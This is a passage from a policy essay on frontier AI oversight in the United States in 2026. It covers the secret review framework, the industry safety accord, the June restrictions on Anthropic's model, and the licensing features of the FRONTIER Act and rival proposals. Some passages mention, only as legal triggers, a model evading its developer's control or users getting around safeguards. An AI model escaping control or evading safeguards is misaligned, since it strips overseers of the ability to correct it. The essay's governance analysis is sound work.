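Secrecy also helps incumbents, even if no official means to favour them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Firms that know the rules can prepare for them, while others may not even know whether their models are covered. Familiar drug companies have a similar advantage at the FDA, but the AI companies' advantage would disappear if the government published the rules.

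On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a safety accord. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent committee of its board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord created no regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply.

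Administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If each company hires its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the audit firms in Gujarat did before the experiment. The accord adds no licence, because it doesn't make release depend on passing an audit. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord suggests its measures might eventually become law. Six large companies could therefore shape the rules for smaller rivals.

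### Is it a licence?

*De facto licensing* means that firms need official consent to act although no law creates a licence. Critics with very different politics think the United States now has it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the events of June as confirming an earlier warning that the voluntary order would require preapproval in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that what happened to Anthropic implicitly threatens every later developer. The Cato Institute, which opposes most regulation, calls the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise".

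The description fits June and July. Anthropic declined a request to pause, and the government took the model off the market. OpenAI received a request two weeks later and complied. It may have agreed with officials about the danger, but it had also just seen that a company that refused could have its model taken off the market.

It is less certain that consent is now a general requirement. Some of the critics' evidence is weak. The Center for American Progress treats the words "green light" as formalising government approval, but a journalist used them to describe the end of a delay that OpenAI had accepted. The Cato Institute says the Fable case shows that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it had allowed the testing but refused to pause the release. That makes the practice look more like a licence, because taking part in the tests was not enough.

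The critics also disagree about what is wrong. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight but objects to a decision made after release, without agreed thresholds, under a law designed for another purpose. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Cato Institute also dislikes formal preapproval but prefers it to the current use of export controls, because an agency like the FDA has to give technical reasons and let companies appeal. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review, so Anthropic's best recourse was to negotiate. Bills now before Congress would replace the current practice with a written procedure.

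### Favour or caution?

The strongest reason to suspect that politics influenced the June directive is the government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic had sought limits on military use of its models, including for surveillance and autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, the Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. Three months later, another department, without giving written reasons, ordered it to restrict its best models. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the government treated two companies differently over the same demonstrated ability.

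The way the dispute ended is also consistent with favouritism. Senior executives, including Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, met Lutnick and other officials privately. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that the talks went more smoothly because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had resisted several of the administration's demands, took little part. Who negotiates shouldn't affect what a technical judgement concludes, although it can easily affect how quickly two sides reach one.

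There is also good evidence that the government was trying to control a hazard. Anthropic had described the danger in April and restricted Mythos because of it, so officials did not invent it as a pretext. The government said it worried that someone could get around the safeguards, which was relevant to that danger. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That would explain why the restrictions were short even if the model changed little.

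OpenAI's treatment is the most useful evidence on whether the government singled Anthropic out. OpenAI had signed a contract to supply AI for classified military systems the day after the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, yet the government also delayed GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this delay to show that Anthropic had not been singled out. The two delays were similar in length, at 18 days from the directive to the lifting of controls on Fable 5 and 12 days from GPT-5.6's limited release to its reported clearance. If the government had only wanted to punish Anthropic, it would have had no need to hold back a company it was working with.

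But officials treated the two companies differently. OpenAI got a request before its launch and could prepare, whereas Anthropic had to cut off existing customers within hours. Timing and Anthropic's refusal to pause may explain the difference. Officials may also have learned from the first case, or wanted to look even-handed after it. With only one company in each position, there is no way to separate these explanations.

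The quick restoration rules out a lasting attempt to ruin Anthropic. It fits equally well with a security problem that the two sides solved and with a government that wanted a more cooperative company and got one. On balance, the public evidence suggests that the government acted mainly out of a real concern about hacking. The quarrel may well have affected how harshly it acted, and nothing published so far excludes that.

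### The four tests

The chip licences and the model restrictions can both be put to the four tests of hazard control, with uneven results.

| Test | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Are refused applicants more dangerous than accepted ones? | Doubtful: approved buyers include companies now on a Pentagon list | Unknown: the test and its results are classified |
| Do the conditions concern the hazard? | Mostly, but the payments do not | Partly: testing and safeguards do, but the framework is secret |
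| Do connections predict approval among equally safe applicants? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does harm fall? | Unknown | Unknown |

Public records are not enough to determine whether connections influenced these decisions. There are only two prominent cases involving models, and they differ in too many ways for a useful comparison. There may be enough chip decisions for a study like the one of tariff exemptions, but a researcher would need the refusals and some measure of how dangerous each buyer was. A list of trusted-partner applicants and the outcomes would allow a similar study for models without revealing anything about how a model hacks.

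We can't yet tell whether these decisions reduced harm. Nobody has published evidence that the June restrictions prevented an attack, and the restrictions also took the models away from people who were using them to repair software. Measuring the effect of the chip decisions would require estimating what Chinese developers and the Chinese military would have built under the old controls, and accounting for Beijing's own restrictions on imports.

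The case for drift is stronger for chips than for models, because the chip controls are old enough to compare over time. In 2022 officials looked mainly at the danger of the chip and its buyer. Since August 2025 a licence has also depended on what the seller pays, which fits the definition of drift even though the money goes to the public. The model restrictions are too recent to have drifted. They began in June 2026, when there was both a plausible hazard and a political quarrel, and no rules were published, so it may never be possible to tell how much the hazard and the quarrel each mattered.

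## Which proposed frontier AI licences contain the features that limit drift?

Most proposals before Congress in late 2026 would not create a licence for AI models. Developers could still release a model without permission, and the government would need a reason to stop them. Unlike the New York police, officials would have no approvals to sell, but they could act against one company and leave an equally dangerous rival alone.

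### Why frontier AI is hard to license

A licensing office for frontier AI would have very few applicants. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. Researchers studying tariff exemptions had thousands of requests to compare. With five companies, each building a different model, nobody could show statistically that a well-connected applicant did better than an equally safe rival.

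Having few firms to regulate can also be an advantage. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) suggest in *An FDA for AI?* that approval regulation may work best when the regulator can watch every firm in the industry. They write that drug approval is possible because the regulator can identify the product and the firm behind it, can see that the firm has tested it, and knows most of what might go wrong. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have established ways to measure the damage.

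Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI meets several of these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define exactly, and nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the worst harms. Harm may spread beyond the model's user, and several organisations may share the work of building and running the model.

These are mainly safety problems, but they also make favouritism easier. An official who approves a drug after a trial has shown that it kills people is taking an obvious risk. When test results are inconclusive, honest officials might disagree, so it is hard to catch an official who favours a friend.

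The applicants also have most of the expertise. According to Khan, a good evaluation needs access to the model, the latest testing methods and the developers' own specialists, none of which the government now has. OpenAI therefore wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to develop its methods with the companies it will test. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from those who know the technology best.

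Standards can come to favour incumbents without anyone being dishonest. A company's engineers may believe that the tests they already run are the right ones, and a newcomer with a different method then has to justify it. But incumbents don't always control the standards. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's trial requirements grew out of advances elsewhere, including work at the National Cancer Institute. An AI regulator would need a similar source of knowledge outside the companies.

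The government may also have to keep its evidence secret for safety reasons. Another difficulty is that it buys AI from some of the companies it would judge, and has quarrelled with Anthropic over military use.

### Licences, powers to block and duties to report

In 2023 Microsoft and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were among those who proposed licences for AI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an "FDA-like" regime. Libertarian writers and organisations quickly opposed licensing, and Congress did not enact it.

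The current bill closest to a licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. If that agency could then let companies resume one at a time, each permission would be very valuable because the company's competitors would still be paused.

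Several other proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the bill under negotiation in the Senate, would give the government a power to block. They resemble the "general permit" that Biber and Ruhl describe.

A third group requires developers to report or to submit to testing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, developers would not need approval before release or have to fix problems the tests found. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner has also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The bill provides for an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model. A duty to give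 testers access becomes a licence if they can also refuse the release.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, also relied mainly on reports and audits. It covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year by private organisations certified by CAISI. The draft's ban on new state laws about how companies build models would have expired after three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors split up the draft because it concerned the work of as many as eight House committees. The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act.

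### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, has the most detailed safeguards of any of these proposals. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

The bill covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it adds duties as companies grow. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions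 are adequate.

Only the verifiers need a licence that officials can refuse on the merits. Large developers must file a registration statement and pay a fee to build or run a frontier model, but under the bill, officials can't reject a complete filing. A verifier must satisfy a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it is independent of the industry and that every part of its testing plan is "adequate", a word that leaves plenty of room for judgement. An official who wanted to help a developer could do so indirectly, by licensing a lenient verifier.

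The developer would choose and pay its verifier, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there. The bill has some protection against the lenient auditing that resulted in Gujarat. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same moment, so the developer can't ask for changes first. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the findings. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it has passed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might collect fees for years before anyone found out. The bill also doesn't assign verifiers to developers at random, although random assignment was part of the Gujarat reform.

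The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

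The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. Before that, the developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The Secretary can renew the order only by making a new finding. The order must also state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer has met them. That requirement would have answered one of the main complaints about June 2026, when it was unclear what Anthropic had to do.

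The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and send every order to Congress within three days. A developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence, and can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. No other official, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

These limits are much stricter than anything that applied in June, but some have gaps:

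- **Technical evidence.** The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for one. Nothing in the bill requires it to publish any.
- **Choice of users.** An order can apply to particular people or groups, so the Secretary could let some customers keep a model and take it away from their competitors.
- **Other grounds.** The ban on action by other officials covers only action taken because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could give a different reason, such as a lesser security risk, and use export controls as before.
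- **The threshold.** The Under Secretary can raise the 10²⁶ figure but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the line.
- **Government use.** Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk, which leaves out some of the uses over which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed.

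### A judge, an evaluator or a private certifier

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a "duty of care", requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test models. The government could also block unsafe models, and companies could go to federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore too early to say how much discretion officials would have, which would depend partly on how "reasonable" is defined.

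Anthropic's draft, which Politico revealed in October, gives the final decision to a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model and that no other agency could suspend one. The thresholds of harm match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the list of causes is shorter: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

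OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, would instead require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI couldn't block their release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. As Khan observes, CAISI's capacity therefore limits how much the evaluation matters. A small office with five models to test at once would let some through unexamined. OpenAI would also keep developers liable for severe harm, which would give them a reason to take a bad result seriously, but the blueprint doesn't explain how the liability would work.

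Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed in 2025 to leave most oversight of developers to competing private certifiers. The government would license the certifiers and could revoke the licence of any certifier that neglected its job. Developers could choose whether to apply for certification, which would protect them from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models.

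Competition between certifiers limits favouritism, as Shleifer and Vishny described, because a developer can leave a certifier that treats it unfairly. It also lets a careless developer look for the most lenient certifier. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, answers that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate. Revocation would work well for frequent, minor failures, but it is much less reassuring if the first visible failure is a catastrophe.

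| | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks, September 2026 | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint | Ball's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type** | Power to block, with duties to report | Power to block, with a duty of care | Power to block through a court, with duties to report | Duty to submit to testing | Voluntary certificate |
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Commerce | Government; its exact power is unsettled | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer | A private certifier |
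| **Standard** | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Catastrophic risk and reasonable care, both still undefined | Same figures, with fewer causes | "Severe risk", undefined | The certifier's own published standards |
| **Who tests** | Licensed verifiers, for very large developers | Government auditors | Registered evaluators | CAISI, with private auditors | The certifier |
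| **Are reasons published?** | Yes for final orders; provisional ones go to Congress | Unsettled | Normally, as a court ruling | Developers publish their own reports | Standards are published |
| **Appeal** | Hearing, then federal court | Federal court | The case begins in court | None needed, as CAISI can't block | Another certifier |
| **Who is exempt** | Models below 10²⁶ calculations; smaller developers from most duties | Less advanced models | Developers below the size threshold | Models below an undefined threshold | Anyone who doesn't apply |
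| **When it expires** | Orders after 45 or 90 days; the power itself does not | Unsettled | No end date reported | Evaluation ends at a deadline | Certifiers must renew their licences |

### Two companies under two systems

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have new models that are equally risky. Birch gets on well with the Secretary of Commerce, while Alder has just refused a military contract. Each model would earn $10 million a day.

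Under a licence like the FDA's, neither company can release its model until the government approves it. Suppose Birch gets approval after 30 days and Alder after 180. Alder loses 150 days of sales compared with Birch, worth $1.5 billion, and many of its customers may sign up with Birch in the meantime. The Secretary can cause this delay without refusing Alder, by repeatedly asking for one more test. Such requests are easy to defend because nobody in the field agrees on the right tests.

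Under the FRONTIER Act, both companies release their models on the first day. The Secretary can suspend Alder's model with a provisional order, but only for 45 days, which costs Alder up to $450 million. Alder can ask for a hearing within ten days of the order and must get a decision within 30 days of asking, although the Secretary may pick the hearing officer. To keep the model off the market longer, the Secretary has to publish a written finding and be ready to defend it before a judge. Before having to justify the decision in public, a Secretary with a grudge can therefore cost Alder less than a third as much as under the licence.

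But suppose both models have a dangerous flaw. The licence keeps them off the market for at least 30 days, during which a test may reveal it. Under the FRONTIER Act, they are available immediately. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster on any given day, and verifiers take 60 days to find the flaw, the chance of at least one disaster by then is roughly 11%. A verifier with continuous access might find the flaw before release, which would reduce this risk, but the bill does not require developers to delay release until verifiers have checked the model.

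When the verifiers find the flaw, they must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they think the danger is imminent. The Secretary can then suspend Alder's model and leave Birch's alone. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to act, to answer a verifier by any deadline, or to give a written reason for doing nothing. Alder can complain about its own suspension, but that won't take Birch's model off the market.

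Anthropic's draft would protect Alder better, because Alder would lose no sales until a judge agreed to halt its model. But a dangerous model would also stay available while the judge considered the evidence. Birch could benefit from the same gap, since the judge can act only if the Commerce Department asks. Both bills do much more to prevent unfair suspension than unfair leniency, which is the more dangerous kind of favouritism. A requirement to answer every verifier's warning in writing, with a copy to Congress, would help close this gap.

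### Would a gate protect the big companies?

Critics object that any checkpoint, however well designed, will end up protecting large companies. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. Whether the audits and evaluations keep start-ups out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for them, and the blueprint leaves both undecided.

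Supporters of the bills reply that size thresholds solve this problem, and they are mostly right about the cost. A company that has just become "large" under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $330 million a year. If paperwork and audits cost it $10 million a year, that is about 3% of its AI spending. The same sum could ruin a 20-person company, but such a company is exempt.

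Thresholds do less to limit incumbents' influence over the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safety framework must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, which in an industry of five companies will largely be those companies' own. Each developer also chooses the level of risk that triggers its precautions, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI safety rules, wrote to Senate leaders with other organisations to demand that the government set binding standards itself. That would reduce the companies' formal control over the standards but wouldn't remove their influence, because officials would still need to learn from them.

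Officials can also adjust a threshold to help one firm more easily when the rule covers five firms than when it covers thousands. Raising the revenue limit slightly might exempt a single company. The FRONTIER Act makes this hard to do quietly, because the Under Secretary would have to consult the public and wait at least 180 days.

Another objection is that a power to block invites political pressure whatever the statute says. The Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure, and the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary overrule the specialist Under Secretary, whom the Secretary also appoints. A president who wanted to punish a company would have to influence only the Secretary. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes Ball, who worries about testing turning into a licence. Ball praised OpenAI's blueprint because a civilian agency would do most of the testing without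 classifying it. Outsiders could see more easily whether officials had treated two companies alike if the testing were unclassified.

The best reply to this objection is that the government already uses this power without rules. In August, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and unclear standards (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If Congress does nothing, officials can still call a company and ask it to wait, or send a directive under the export laws. A statute requiring deadlines, published reasons and review by a judge would give a badly treated company more protection than it has now.

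This reply holds only if the statute replaces the informal power, because otherwise companies would face both it and the new formal power to block. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both contain clauses meant to prevent this by barring other officials from acting. Those clauses are probably the most important protection against drift in either text, so the gap in the FRONTIER Act's version is a serious weakness.

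The same clauses may be hard to enact, because they take power from the president who would have to sign them. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Ya Libnan took as evidence that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but they will need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Who gains from the companies' proposals

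OpenAI and Anthropic would both benefit from their own proposals. In June, OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Under the blueprint it had published a few weeks earlier, a company would know in advance how long an evaluation could last and could release its model at the end regardless of the result. Federal law would also immediately replace state laws on the same risks, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. Khan regards that gap, during which developers would be lightly regulated, as the plan's main danger.

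Anthropic's draft would have prevented the order that took its own models off the market, unless the Commerce Department had persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was near. It would also override some state laws, although the company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority until a strong federal law existed. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Small competitors would therefore avoid the costs, which is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants to keep newcomers out. However, a company that already does extensive safety testing would have less to change than its large rivals.

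As with Yandle's bootleggers, self-interest doesn't make a proposal bad. Requiring a judge's approval is a safeguard against favouritism, whoever suggests it. But OpenAI left out a power to block, and Anthropic made that power narrow and hard to use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

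### What the Constitution allows

American courts are especially suspicious of licences to speak, which they call prior restraints. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* that a film censor must either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that it is unlawful. Three years later the Court struck down Chicago's system, partly because the city could take 50 to 57 days before going to court. In a case about permits for marches, the Court also held that officials need narrow and definite standards when they license speech. That rule exists largely to stop officials from favouring speakers they like.

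Whether these cases apply to AI models is unsettled. In 1999 a federal appeals panel decided that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government's export licences for it were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it is not binding. A model is also less like speech than source code is, because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read. A developer could reply that the model produces text and that people use it to write and learn. The government's best answer is probably that it wants to prevent a weapon or a cyberattack, regardless of what text the model produces.

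If the speech cases apply, the blocking power in Anthropic's draft is the easiest to defend in court, because the government must go to a judge before it can stop anything. The FRONTIER Act is more open to challenge because a provisional order takes effect at once and can last up to 45 days. The developer has to bring the case, and during that time can do so only on constitutional grounds. The Act's high threshold of harm and its requirement for written findings would help the government defend it. An open-ended discretionary licence, like those some people proposed in 2023, would be the hardest to defend.

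Private certifiers raise a different constitutional question. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, because Congress had given public power to private competitors. But the Court allows private bodies to assist an agency that keeps control of the decisions, and in 2025 it upheld such an arrangement for telephone subsidies. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would probably pass this test, since they can only report and recommend. Ball's certifiers have another defence, which is that developers could choose not to use them. Letting a board of established AI companies decide whether a newcomer could release a model would be much harder to justify.
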